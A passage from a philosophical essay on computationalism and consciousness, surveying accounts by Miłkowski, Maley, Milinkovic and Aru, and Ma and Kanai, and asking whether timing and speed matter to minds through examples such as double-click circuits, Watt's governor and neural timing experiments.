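Miłkowski imagines a Turing machine built of steel and rubber that reads a "T" or an "F" on a paper tape and replaces it with the other letter. Its reading head is so worn that it tears the paper instead of producing a letter. The formal automaton that describes the machine implies only that it is no longer computing correctly, whereas an engineer could predict the tear from a blueprint. Miłkowski thinks breakdowns matter because researchers use the effects of brain damage to work out which computations a brain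 carries out.

In his second example, a Linux laptop emulates an old Macintosh running a word processor. Describing the laptop as a Macintosh leaves out the emulator, a program that can fail and that a real Macintosh does not contain.

Chalmers could answer that a finer automaton would have separate parts for the reading head and the imitating program. Miłkowski considers an even more flexible formalism, the abstract state machine, which lets a programmer add detail until the description reaches the final implementation. He argues that this would not be enough, because standard formal models describe the steps of a process but not its speed. Psychologists rely on speed to choose between models, since a process that works on several items at once may give the same answers as one that takes them in turn, but can take a different amount of time.

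Miłkowski also objects to how Chalmers treats analog systems. Chalmers says that because these systems are noisy, a digital machine could simulate any of them closely enough. But the causal processes in the simulation differ from those in the original. If only digital automata compute, the analog process is not a computation, though a digital simulation of it is. Miłkowski finds this especially odd because Chalmers holds that simulating cognition amounts to having it.

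His alternative is to describe a computation in two parts. The first is an abstract specification of what the system does, including every variable that makes a causal difference. The second is a blueprint of the mechanism at three levels:

- The contextual level shows what the mechanism is for. A computer in a missile, for example, steers the missile.
- The isolated level shows the parts of the mechanism and how they interact. This is where the causal organisation has to match the abstract specification.
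- The constitutive level shows what makes up those parts.

Researchers must be able to identify the parts at the lowest level without relying on their computational roles. This rules out Putnam's rock, because nothing in the rock's makeup corresponds to a state defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇".

Critics of computationalism often point out that Turing machines have no real time. Miłkowski argues that this confuses a model with what it represents, because a physical system can have timing that the model leaves out. He gives the example of a standard map of Warsaw, which does not show the kiosks that sell apples. The map would not explain why he regularly walks several hundred metres north of his flat, but the kiosks still exist.

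In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, Miłkowski agrees that cognition needs more than computing. He says that a brain is not a mere computer, because it also needs a body, an environment and representations of the world. He defends only the weaker thesis that cognition literally involves computation and could not occur without it. Evidence that minds depend on timing does not threaten this thesis. Piccinini's computationalism survives many objections for the same reason, since he claims that computations explain what people do but leaves open whether computing is enough for a mind.

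*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that this protection has a drawback. Piccinini thinks that agency requires more than computation, and Miłkowski thinks that only some computational systems have agency. If consciousness depends on agency, neither account implies that a machine is conscious just because it computes.

Finding cognition without computation would refute Miłkowski's thesis, but the account of information in his survey makes such a case almost impossible to find. He counts anything that can be in more than one state as carrying information, and he grants that all physical causation then involves information processing. In his 2011 paper he is stricter and requires a mechanism with a function, which excludes tornadoes and piles of sand. Under that requirement, a cognitive capacity would be a counterexample if its best explanation included no mechanism whose function was to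 process information.

### What Turing machines leave out

Dean Petters and Achim Jung reach a similar view by asking what the Church-Turing thesis covers. It concerns machines that receive a finite input, work undisturbed and return a finite output. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, list seven things that such a machine lacks and that matter in cognitive science:

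- Interaction: the machine can receive new input while it is running, and can remember earlier exchanges.
- Concurrency: several processes can run at once, at speeds that vary independently.
- Continuity: a process can go on indefinitely, like an operating system, without ever producing a final answer.
- Real time: steps have durations, and the machine can measure them.
- Richer input: the machine can receive signals from sensors, or an endless stream of data.
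- Indeterminacy: the machine can use truly random numbers.
- Self-reflection: a program can examine its own workings.

Petters and Jung do not claim that any of these would let a machine compute a function that Turing machines cannot. They compare the functions to bricks. Even if all bricks are equivalent for building, it does not follow that all houses are. For example, a computer with a clock can tell a double-click from two separate clicks by how much physical time passes between them.

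They conclude that a computational theory of consciousness can require some of these features and need not imply that every Turing machine running the right program is conscious. They also think this defeats the Chinese Room argument, which is meant to apply to all programs.

They are right about the Church-Turing thesis, but their reply to Searle is less convincing. To illustrate self-reflection, they note that a function in the programming language Lisp can distinguish being called with "7" from being called with "3+4", while a function in Java receives only the number 7. But a Turing machine running a Lisp interpreter receives these expressions as different strings of symbols, so it can distinguish them too, and so could Searle if he memorised the interpreter.

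Real time is a greater difficulty for Searle, because he could not carry out millions of steps in half a second. But this reply makes understanding depend on speed, so it helps a computationalist only if speed is part of the computation. Petters and Jung also do not say which of the seven features a mind needs. A theory that said some of these features were sufficient would be false if a system had all of those but no mind. Their general suggestion is too unspecific to test this way.

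### The brain as an analog computer

The philosopher Corey Maley wants an empirical test for whether the brain is a computer at all. The mathematical theory of computation cannot supply one, he argues, just as number theory cannot tell us how to divide a cloudy sky into individual clouds. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, proposes that a physical system computes if it meets two conditions:

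1. It contains physical representations.
2. A mechanism manipulates them, and this mechanism responds to and changes only the physical properties that do the representing.

A digital computer might represent the number 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog computer might represent it with a single element at 86 volts. Changing these voltages in the right way is computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not, because the circuit's temperature represents nothing. Lifts and door locks go through definite states, but they do not compute either, because those states do not represent anything.

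Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt. The moth's ear sends nerve impulses at a frequency that rises with the loudness of the bat's call. At low frequencies the moth turns away from the sound, and at high frequencies it makes sudden evasive movements, such as closing its wings. The frequency represents how close the bat is, and the moth's neural circuitry uses it to select a response. Maley classifies this as analog representation because one magnitude stands for another.

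Frequency is a timing property. If every interval between the impulses doubled, the impulses would arrive in the same order but at half the frequency, and the rest of the moth's nervous system would respond as if the bat were farther away. On Maley's account, the moth would then represent something different, even though a description of only the order of the impulses would be the same.

On this account, a brain would not compute if it had no representations, or if its mechanisms also responded to properties that did not represent anything. For example, if the moth's choice of movement depended on the temperature of a nerve as well as on the frequency of its impulses, the circuit would not be computing. Maley already accepts that much of what neurons do has nothing to do with computing. Like Miłkowski, he defends a claim about how brains work, which could be true even if computing were not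 enough for a mind.

### The charge of redefinition

A critic can accuse all these philosophers of saving computationalism by changing the meaning of "computation". The strong thesis was interesting because it implied that speed and materials were irrelevant. If a mind turns out to depend on speed, someone who then counts speed as computational seems to have given up the strong thesis while keeping its name. Harnad made a similar complaint when Hayes denied that Searle implements the program. He called this "bad news for implementation-independence" and said that researchers should have settled what counts as an implementation before applying computation to the mind.

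A circuit can detect double-clicks by using a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, to track the time between clicks. The first click charges the capacitor to 5 volts, and the charge then leaks away. If a second click arrives while the voltage is still above 1 volt, the circuit opens a file and empties the capacitor.

| Current state | Event | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Click | None | Armed |
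| Armed | Click | "Open" | Idle |
| Armed | Voltage falls to 1 | None | Idle |

The voltage after *t* seconds depends on a constant τ, which measures how slowly the charge leaks:

$$V(t)=5e^{-t/\tau} \qquad\qquad V(t)=1 \ \text{ when } \ t=\tau\ln 5\approx 1.6\,\tau$$

A fast circuit with τ = 0.3 seconds opens the file only if the second click comes within about half a second of the first. In a slow circuit with τ = 30 seconds, the second click can come up to 48 seconds later. If someone makes two clicks two seconds apart, the slow circuit opens the file and the fast one does nothing.

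On a strict account, the two circuits implement the same computation because both follow the table, which specifies what happens if the voltage falls to 1 before the second click, but not how long the fall takes. A wide account includes the duration in the specification, so the two circuits implement different computations. If circuits like these were part of a brain, and the person were conscious with the fast circuits but not with the slow ones, strong computationalism in its usual form would be false. This case would not show the wide version to be false, because the two brains would be running different computations.

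The critic is right that including durations gives up implementation-independence as computationalists originally understood it. If C is the table and C_T is the table with its durations, a defender of the wide account can no longer hold that all implementations of C have the same mental states, only that all implementations of C_T do.

But the wide thesis makes a substantive claim and doesn't merely change how a word is used. A small tank of water could replace the capacitor, draining at the same proportional rate, with a float that returns the circuit to its idle state when the water falls to a fifth of its starting level. This circuit would have the same C_T as the fast one but contain a different material. The wide thesis implies that the replacement would make no mental difference, so the thesis is false if the replacement would make one.

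| Compared with the fast circuit | Transitions only | Transitions and durations | Miłkowski's full blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capacitor | Same | Different | Different |
| Water tank with the same delay | Same | Same | Different |

Even the water tank has a different blueprint on Miłkowski's account. This is not a problem for him, because he does not claim that systems must share a blueprint to share a mind, or that a computation's blueprint is enough for a mind. To turn his account into a strong thesis, someone would have to say which parts of the blueprint matter.

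Maley also answers the charge by pointing to the people who computed for a living before machines replaced them. They used slide rules, which represent numbers by lengths, as well as written digits, and Turing modelled only their work with digits. Analog computing is therefore older than the strict definition, and the strict definition is the one that changed the meaning of the word.

That is a good defence of the word "computation", but it does not restore the original thesis. Each physical property a defender adds to the specification reduces the number of systems that meet it. If the specification included every physical property, the thesis would be only that physically identical systems have the same minds, which Searle could accept. A wide account is worth defending as an account of minds only if its defenders specify which properties it leaves out before the evidence comes in.

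### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru tie computation much more closely to the brain. They published their theory, biological computationalism, in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews*, and Milinkovic summarises it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). He describes three features of computation in the brain:

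- It is hybrid, in the sense that discrete events and continuous changes affect each other. A neuron's impulses are all-or-none, but they depend on voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly, and they change these in turn.
- It is scale-inseparable. Ion channels, neurons, circuits and the whole brain affect one another so closely that no level contains the algorithm while the levels below merely carry it out.
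- It is metabolically grounded. The brain has little energy to spare, and this shapes what it can represent and how it learns.

Milinkovic and Aru use "hybrid" differently from Harnad. They count both the discrete and the continuous processes as computation, whereas Harnad's hybrid system combines computation with something else.

Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, point to dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Electrical activity can travel along a dendrite in both directions, which makes the dendrite sensitive to the order and timing of the signals. Electric fields in brain tissue also make neurons more or less likely to fire, without acting through synapses. They say that computational time in the brain is physical time. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist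 Dean Buonomano draws a similar contrast between a digital computer, which can be paused without affecting its computation, and the brain, whose activity unfolds in real time.

The charge of redefinition is harder to answer here. Milinkovic writes that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". Taken literally, this means that any change of material changes the computation, so computation is not implementation-independent at all. But he also says that consciousness need not be limited to carbon-based life, because another material might support the same kind of organisation. The theory then has to provide a description that fits both the brain and the other material. Milinkovic says he is still working on a formal definition of biological computation. Until he has one, it will be hard to tell whether a given artificial system has the right organisation.

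His evidence comes partly from a measure of how closely the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. He reports that this dependence is stronger in people who are awake than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine, however, it is in some cases stronger than in waking. It is weaker in deep sleep, but also in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. If dreaming is a form of consciousness, the REM result counts against using the measure to tell whether someone is conscious.

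Even a perfect correlation between consciousness and the three features Milinkovic and Aru identify would not show that those features are part of what consciousness is. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not established this, and that the features might only reflect how evolution happened to produce consciousness. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) makes a related point about continuity. A digital computer cannot exactly reproduce the path of a chaotic continuous system, because tiny rounding errors grow into large differences, but it may still capture whatever matters for consciousness. Chalmers argued much the same from the brain's noisiness.

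Milinkovic says that the three features are "at best necessary" for consciousness. A conscious system that lacked any one of them would therefore refute the theory, but an unconscious system that had all three would not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes conventional digital computers as lacking all three, so such a computer would be a clear counterexample if anyone could establish that it was conscious.

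Some critics think that even this theory gives computation too large a role. *From Maps to Metabolism* reports Nasuto and Bishop's argument that using living neurons only as a computer's physical medium would not give the computer's states any meaning. For that, the neurons would have to belong to a system that maintains itself, as an organism does.

### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that if consciousness is computational, it can depend only on computations that a system performs regardless of how anyone describes it. They propose two criteria for recognising these computations.

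The first requirement is that the computational property must not depend on how anyone labels it. Someone could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth or as a list of share prices, so neither reading describes a property of the circuit itself. A heart, by contrast, builds up pressure and moves fluid whether or not anyone calls it a pump.

The second is that the property must belong to an organised set of variables that constrain one another, and that interventions must reveal this organisation. A table that lists a reply to every possible input fails because it has no such organisation. A recording of a system's activity fails because changing one moment of the recording does not change what comes next. A two-metal strip that bends when heated responds reliably to interventions, but fails because it has only one relevant variable. Even the bell-ringing counter with two wheels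 seems to fail on a strict reading, since the L wheel affects the H wheel but never the other way round.

These criteria are meant to be necessary, not sufficient. They exclude some candidates for the basis of consciousness without choosing among the rest.

Ma and Kanai accept that scientists must choose where a system ends, which variables to measure and which interventions to try. A sceptic might conclude that the computation therefore depends on an observer, but Ma and Kanai deny that these choices are arbitrary in the way labels are. Unlike a change of label, which never affects predictions, a bad choice of variables can lead scientists to predict effects that do not occur. Once scientists have made these choices well, the system's responses determine how finely to divide its states.

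The delays in the double-click circuits do not depend on labels, and an experimenter can discover them by clicking twice at different intervals. A description that records only the order of events cannot predict whether a second click after two seconds will open the file. Ma and Kanai's approach therefore seems to favour including the delay. This shows that the delay matters to what the circuit does, but we cannot determine from the two criteria whether a similar delay matters to a mind.

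Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply the approach to simulated brains. In earlier work they had treated two states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible series of inputs:

$$b_x(w)=o(\delta^*(x,w)) \qquad\qquad x\sim y \iff b_x(w)=b_y(w)\ \text{ for every } w$$

Here δ*(*x*, *w*) is the state that the system reaches if it starts in *x* and receives the inputs *w*, and *o* gives the output in that state. This definition needs no labels, but it leaves out how a system works inside. It gives the same structure to the counter with two wheels and to the single wheel with four positions, since both ring a bell at every fourth press. Kanai and Ma therefore extend it to include intervening on the internal parts and measuring them. Turning one wheel by hand while leaving the other alone would then distinguish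 the two machines.

They conclude that if consciousness depends on this richer structure, any physical system that realises it is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. They add that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must identify a relevant structure that it lacks. They also accept that if consciousness is a physical process like heating, as Harnad suggests it may be, a digital simulation might not be conscious.

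Two systems that realised the same structure but differed in experience would refute their view. Whether two systems realise the same structure depends on which interventions and measurements its proponents allow. If they allowed warming a wire and measuring its resistance, copper and gold wires would realise different structures, and a silicon chip could probably never share the structure of a brain. If they allowed only the interventions that neurons themselves respond to, a chip might share that structure, and an experience that changed with the material would count against their view.

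## Does timing matter to the mind?

Adding durations to the definition of a computation is worth the trouble only if durations make a difference to minds. The claim that they do can mean at least three things. Suppose that neurons A, B and C fire in that order, 10 milliseconds and then 20 milliseconds apart, and compare three ways of changing this:

| | A to B | B to C | How the voltages change |
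|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 20 ms | Smoothly |
| Different absolute speed | 1,000 ms | 2,000 ms | Smoothly |
| Different relative timing | 20 ms | 10 ms | Smoothly |
| Steps instead of continuous change | 10 ms | 20 ms | In tiny jumps |

All four rows have the order A, B, C, so a description that records only the order of the firings treats them as the same. Evidence that one of these changes matters is not evidence that the others do. For example, a tune is still recognisable at half speed, but often not if the musicians keep the order of the notes and change the rhythm. A digital recording that stores the tune as 44,100 separate numbers a second sounds much like the original.

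### Slowing down a mind

A woman catches a ball that takes 0.6 seconds to reach her. Her brain and arm need 0.3 seconds to respond. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that her brain takes one step every 10 milliseconds. Now slow things down by a factor of 100:

| What runs 100 times slower | Ball's flight | Her response | Brain steps during the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 60 |
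| The woman and everything around her | 60 s | 30 s | 60 |
| The woman alone | 0.6 s | 30 s | 0.6 |
| The woman alone, who sees a slowed recording of the ball | 60 s | 30 s | 60 |

A person whose brain slowed down could still catch a ball if her surroundings slowed down equally. Relativity allows something very similar. If a spaceship passed the Earth at 99.995 per cent of the speed of light, everything on board would run about 100 times slower by clocks on Earth, including the brain of an astronaut playing catch. She would notice nothing odd, and by her clocks the people on Earth would be the slow ones. So if a mind has to run at some minimum speed, that speed must be measured by a clock that travels with it. But this does not show that speed is irrelevant, because the astronaut's neurons keep their usual pace relative to every other physical process on the ship.

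If only the woman slows down, the ball is gone before her brain completes a single step. A strict computationalist also expects her experience to differ, because her brain receives different inputs at each step. That doesn't mean her experience has dimmed or stopped. Someone who watches a film at 100 times normal speed will miss the plot but is still wide awake.

The slowed recording is a better test. At each step, the woman's brain now receives the same signals as it did originally, so strict computationalism implies that she has the same experience, spread over a hundred times as long. If she had no experience, strict computationalism would be false.

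In *Mind and Baud Rate*, Suber (1989) imagines turning down the speed of a brain with a knob, and asks whether the mind would cut out at some point, like an engine, or gradually dim, like a light bulb. Speed matters in some systems but not others. A balloon shrinks when the air molecules inside it slow down, but a slow processor does the same work as a fast one. In a note added in 2000, Suber suggests that if a mind could not notice the gaps between its own steps, it might remain just as sharp and only become slower. However, the person whose brain was slowed would give the same reports whether or not their experience had faded, which was also the difficulty with Chalmers's switching experiment.

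In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) raise a similar puzzle about pauses. If someone paused a computation halfway through an experience and left it for 1,000 years, would the experience stretch over the whole period, or would the subject feel nothing in between? A computationalist can compare this to a chess game adjourned overnight, which lasts two days although nothing happens in it while the players sleep. The subject could not notice the pause as it happened, because noticing would take further steps of the computation. Suber points out that people can tell they have been unconscious because they wake up in a characteristic state, whereas a paused machine would resume exactly where it stopped. It could learn about the gap only from something outside, such as a calendar. This is strange, but it does not contradict computationalism.

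### Speed as a condition of intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, uses this to argue that only a biological brain may be able to control a body as well as a human brain does, even if thinking consists in running the right program:

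1. A machine that does one thing at a time can compute whatever a parallel machine can, but it may take far too long to recognise a face or search its memory.
2. The brain works in parallel, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated its speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second, far beyond the computers of the 1980s.
3. If molecules inside each neuron also process information, the true figure could be much higher.
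4. A chip that simulated those molecules would be larger than they are, and might be unable to keep up with them.

Dennett calls the last part speculative. He reports the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás's objection that signals from single molecules would spread through the cell too slowly for the neuron to benefit from the molecules' speed. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, so the argument now depends on the claim about molecules.

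He then compares two systems that run the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he says that we may for this reason call it a mind and not the slow one. But he denies that anything mysterious happens above a critical speed. Speed matters relative to the environment, so slowing down the world would help the slow system as much as speeding up the system would.

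Taken literally, the example refutes strict computationalism, because both twins run the program and only one has a mind. Yet Dennett uses it in defending the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. This makes sense if he counts being able to cope with one's surroundings as part of having a mind. Whether something has a mind then depends partly on its surroundings, as knowing that it is raining does, and Chalmers had already set such properties aside. A strict computationalist can agree that the slow twin would be hopeless at crossing a road and still hold that it has the same thoughts and feelings as the fast one. Suber similarly replies to Dennett that an organism can act successfully only if something like intelligence first arises from its neurons. Dennett's argument gives no reason to think that the slow twin lacks this.

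Paul and Patricia Churchland's 1990 reply to the Chinese Room used an analogy that depends on speed. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark because his hand moves hundreds of trillions of times too slowly to produce visible ones. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that light is not electromagnetic. The Churchlands thought Searle made a similar mistake when he concluded that there was no understanding in the Chinese Room.

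Harnad dismissed the appeal to speed as ad hoc, but the example does show that a slow, hand-operated version of a process may be a poor guide to what the process can do. The analogy's bearing on computationalism is less clear. The man's waves are electromagnetic, like light, but differ from it in frequency and strength. If understanding is like electromagnetic radiation in general, the Chinese Room has some, and speed isn't essential. If understanding is like visible light, the room is too slow to have any, and strict computationalism is false. The Churchlands needed only to show that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about the room. Suber agrees that we shouldn't, and thinks much of the appeal of Searle's argument comes from the room's slowness.

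### The Watt governor

Dennett accepts that thinking is computing and asks how fast it has to be. The philosopher Tim van Gelder denies that it is computing at all. According to his dynamical hypothesis, cognition is the behaviour of a non-computational dynamical system, which is a set of quantities that change together according to equations. His main illustration is the governor usually attributed to James Watt, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, explains how it works:

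1. The engine turns a flywheel, which tends to speed up or slow down as the load and the steam pressure vary.
2. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two arms hang from the spindle on hinges, each with a metal ball at the end.
3. When the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards.
4. As the arms rise, they partly close a valve, so that less steam reaches the engine and it slows down.
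5. When the flywheel slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder contrasts this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's device has no such stages. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine affect each other at every moment, a relation van Gelder calls coupling.

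An engineer can list the computational governor's steps without mentioning how long they take, and then look for parts that are fast enough. Durations enter the description of Watt's governor from the start. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine, then

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=(n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

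Here *n* is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, *g* the strength of gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* the friction at the hinges. The spin pushes the balls outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction damps their motion. The governor depends on relative timing, because with too little friction the arms keep swinging past the right position, and the engine surges and slows instead of settling.

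It also depends on speed, but only relative to gravity. At a steady speed, the arms settle where

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}$$

Suppose the engine normally holds the arms at 60 degrees, where cos θ is ½. If it ran 100 times slower, the right-hand side would be 10,000 times larger, or 5,000. No angle has a cosine greater than 1, so the balls would hang straight down. To slow the whole device without changing its pattern of movement, we would also have to divide the friction by 100 and gravity by 10,000. Similarly, the pattern in the example of the woman and the ball stayed the same only when everything slowed together.

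A computationalist might say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, which would make the governor a simple analog computer. Wheeler reports that van Gelder replies that the angle is a cause of the engine's speed as well as an effect, and that the two match neatly only when the engine is running at a steady speed, which is when it least needs governing. Alistair Isaac thinks that critics of computationalism rely too much on intuitions about such simple devices. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, he proposes the MONIAC as an example instead, a machine that used flowing water to model a national economy and was both a dynamical system and a computer.

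People do sometimes behave like coupled physical systems. The psychologist Scott Kelso asked volunteers to wag their two index fingers. At low speeds they can move the fingers in mirror image or in opposition. If they start in opposition and speed up, at some point the fingers switch to moving in mirror image, even though nobody has decided to change. Kelso and his colleagues described this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

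$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-a\sin\phi-2b\sin 2\phi$$

When the fingers move in opposition, φ = π. If a small disturbance changes this to π + ε, then ε changes at a rate of about (*a* − 4*b*)ε. The disturbance dies away if *b* is more than a quarter of *a* and grows if *b* is less. The ratio of *b* to *a* falls as the fingers move faster, so the pattern eventually breaks down.

A model that left out rates could not explain the switch. But the experiment studies how people coordinate their movements, and doesn't compare two systems that run the same computation but differ mentally. Van Gelder's example also doesn't show that a digital machine could not control an engine. Digital controllers now do this routinely by measuring the engine's speed many times a second. Wheeler accepts that the problem has a computational solution, and insists only that Watt's device is not one. Mitchell, in *Theories of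 structure versus theories of change*, argues that a full account of cognition will need both computational and dynamical ideas. That would be true if the mind were a hybrid, but also if it were a digital computation that a dynamical system carries out.

### Brains in continuous time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth applies the contrast between order and duration to consciousness. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as writing that in computation "only sequence matters". Two steps could be a microsecond or a million years apart without changing the algorithm. A living system, by contrast, must continually resist decay, so its activity is tied to physical time.

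Seth is right about algorithms, but it does not follow that consciousness depends on continuous time. The heart and liver also have to keep working to stay alive. Physical computers have deadlines too, because the charges that store data in an ordinary memory chip leak away and the computer has to refresh them many times a second. We do not conclude that the program depends on the leakage. Seth needs a further reason to think that the brain's constant work against decay contributes to experience and does not merely keep the brain running.

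Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Engineers design computers so that software does not depend on the details of the hardware, but brains evolved without that constraint. For example, some of the impulses that neurons send seem to protect them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the same impulse may both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive. This weakens the assumption that the brain's computation can be separated from its biology, though Seth does not claim to have disproved computationalism.

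Even if a mind needed continuous time, it would not follow that it needed to be alive. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Continuous change is not unique to them, since Watt's governor also changes continuously.

The fact that consciousness seems to flow does not show that it is continuous. A film also seems to flow, although it consists of separate frames. Suber asks whether the people *in* the film could notice the gaps between the frames. If experience consisted of steps, the experience of flowing would itself arise from those steps, and nobody would be there between them to notice a gap.

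Whether change in the brain is truly continuous may also be impossible to test. A computer can replace a smooth change with steps of length *h*:

$$x(t+h)=x(t)+h\,g(x(t))$$

As *h* shrinks, the steps usually approach the smooth curve, and eventually the difference becomes too small for an instrument of limited precision to detect. Campero and colleagues note that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate, but that nobody has shown that brains solve such equations or that consciousness requires it.

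### Clocks and recorded times

Computationalists can also deal with time by giving the system a clock, or by writing durations into the definition of the computation, as the wide accounts do. Miłkowski points out that some formal models of computation already include real time. Campero and colleagues think that including time departs from the letter of computationalism but keeps its spirit, since a digital machine running at the right speed could still qualify.

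The other option is to represent time as a number. A program could receive the list "A at 0 ms, B at 10 ms, C at 30 ms" and work out the intervals by subtraction. Because it handles the durations as data, it could take a microsecond or a year to do this. This option is compatible with strict computationalism, since it doesn't require the program to run at any particular speed. A number that represents 10 milliseconds doesn't last 10 milliseconds, but whether that matters depends on which properties a simulation shares with the thing it simulates, which Harnad and Chalmers dispute.

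Psychologists use speed to choose between models, as in the classic studies of mental rotation that Miłkowski cites. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether they had the same shape. The greater the angle between the objects, the longer people took, as though they were turning one of them in their minds at a steady rate. This suggests how people solve the problem, but it does not show that their experience would be different if the whole process were slower.

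### Microseconds, spikes and smells

Some neural processes depend on very small differences in time. A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If the ears are a distance *d* apart and sound travels at speed *c*, the delay for a distant sound at an angle α from straight ahead is roughly

$$\Delta t=\frac{d}{c}\sin\alpha$$

With *d* = 0.2 metres and *c* = 343 metres a second, the delay is about 580 microseconds for a sound directly to one side and 10 microseconds for a sound one degree from the centre. In 1956, R. G. Klumpp and H. R. Eady played sounds to listeners through headphones and varied the delay between the ears. Under the best conditions, listeners could detect a delay of about 10 microseconds, which is around a hundredth of the duration of a single nerve impulse.

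In barn owls, nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts. Each neuron where these fibres meet responds most strongly when both signals arrive together, so the tiny delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other determines which neurons are most active. Mammals may instead detect this delay by comparing the overall activity of two large groups of neurons. A program connected to two microphones can locate a sound by calculating the same delay, so the timing here carries information that a program could encode.

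Learning can depend on timing over milliseconds. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo grew neurons from the rat hippocampus in a dish and stimulated connected pairs repeatedly. If the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, the connection between them grew stronger. If it fired up to about 20 milliseconds after, the connection grew weaker. Modellers often describe the change in strength, Δ*w*, like this:

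$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t>0\\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t<0\end{cases}$$

Here Δ*t* is the time between the sending neuron firing and the receiving neuron firing, and *A*₊ and *A*₋ set the size of the effect. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a lead of 5 milliseconds strengthens the connection by 78 per cent of the maximum and a lead of 15 milliseconds by 47 per cent. The sending neuron fires first in both cases, so a description that recorded only the order of firing would miss the difference. But the formula is easy to program, and simulations of neural networks often include it. And Bi and Poo measured connections between cells in a dish, not anyone's mental states.

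Experiments on smell come closer to perception, and Campero and colleagues mention smell as a case in which the timing of impulses may matter as well as their rate. Researchers can breed mice whose smell neurons respond to light, then change when they activate the neurons without changing which ones. In 2011, Matthew Smear and colleagues delivered pulses of light at different points in a mouse's sniff. The mice could learn to tell apart two pulses whose timing within the sniff differed by only 10 milliseconds.

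In 2020, Edmund Chong, Dmitry Rinberg and colleagues created an artificial smell in mice by lighting up six small spots in a fixed sequence on the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. The mice received water if they responded to the right sequence. Replacing the first spots in the sequence reduced recognition by up to 30 per cent, while replacing the last ones reduced it by as little as 5 per cent. Recognition also fell when the same spots lit up at different times. Their timing relative to one another mattered much more than their timing relative to the sniff.

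In the same year, Jonathan Gill and colleagues studied timing at the level of individual neurons. Mice could detect one impulse in each of fewer than 20 olfactory bulb neurons if the impulses occurred at the same time, but did worse when the impulses were spread out.

These experiments show that relative timing affects what mice perceive, or at least how they respond. They count against any theory on which only the location or average rate of firing matters, but not against strict computationalism. When a mouse responds to one pattern and ignores another, its brain has produced different outputs, so it has not gone through the same computational states in both cases. An experiment that detects an effect of timing through behaviour, however precise, can show that our description of the computation was incomplete, but it cannot show that the mind changed while the whole computation stayed the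 same.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A test of strict computationalism would have to change the timing and nothing else that belongs to the computation. It might go like this:

1. Researchers write down the computation C that they think is responsible for some experience, such as seeing a red apple. They commit themselves in advance to which durations are not part of C.
2. They build two systems that implement C at different speeds, or with different intervals between the same steps.
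3. They feed both systems the same inputs at the corresponding steps, and check that both go through the same states and give the same outputs.
4. They find out whether both systems see the apple as red.

The first step is difficult but not hopeless. Seth describes measures of whether a high-level description of a system is "closed", meaning that lower-level detail would not improve predictions of what happens at the high level. If the exact times of impulses did not improve predictions about C, that would be a principled reason to leave them out. Otherwise, C would need to include more detail.

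The second step is beyond present technology, and Seth doubts that anyone could do it with a silicon copy of a brain. The replacement parts would have to reproduce the effects of electric fields, metabolism and fine-grained timing. They would also have to respond to substances such as nitric oxide, which drifts freely through cell membranes and acts in a great many places. If the copy failed at even one of these, it might behave differently, in which case the two systems would no longer implement the same C.

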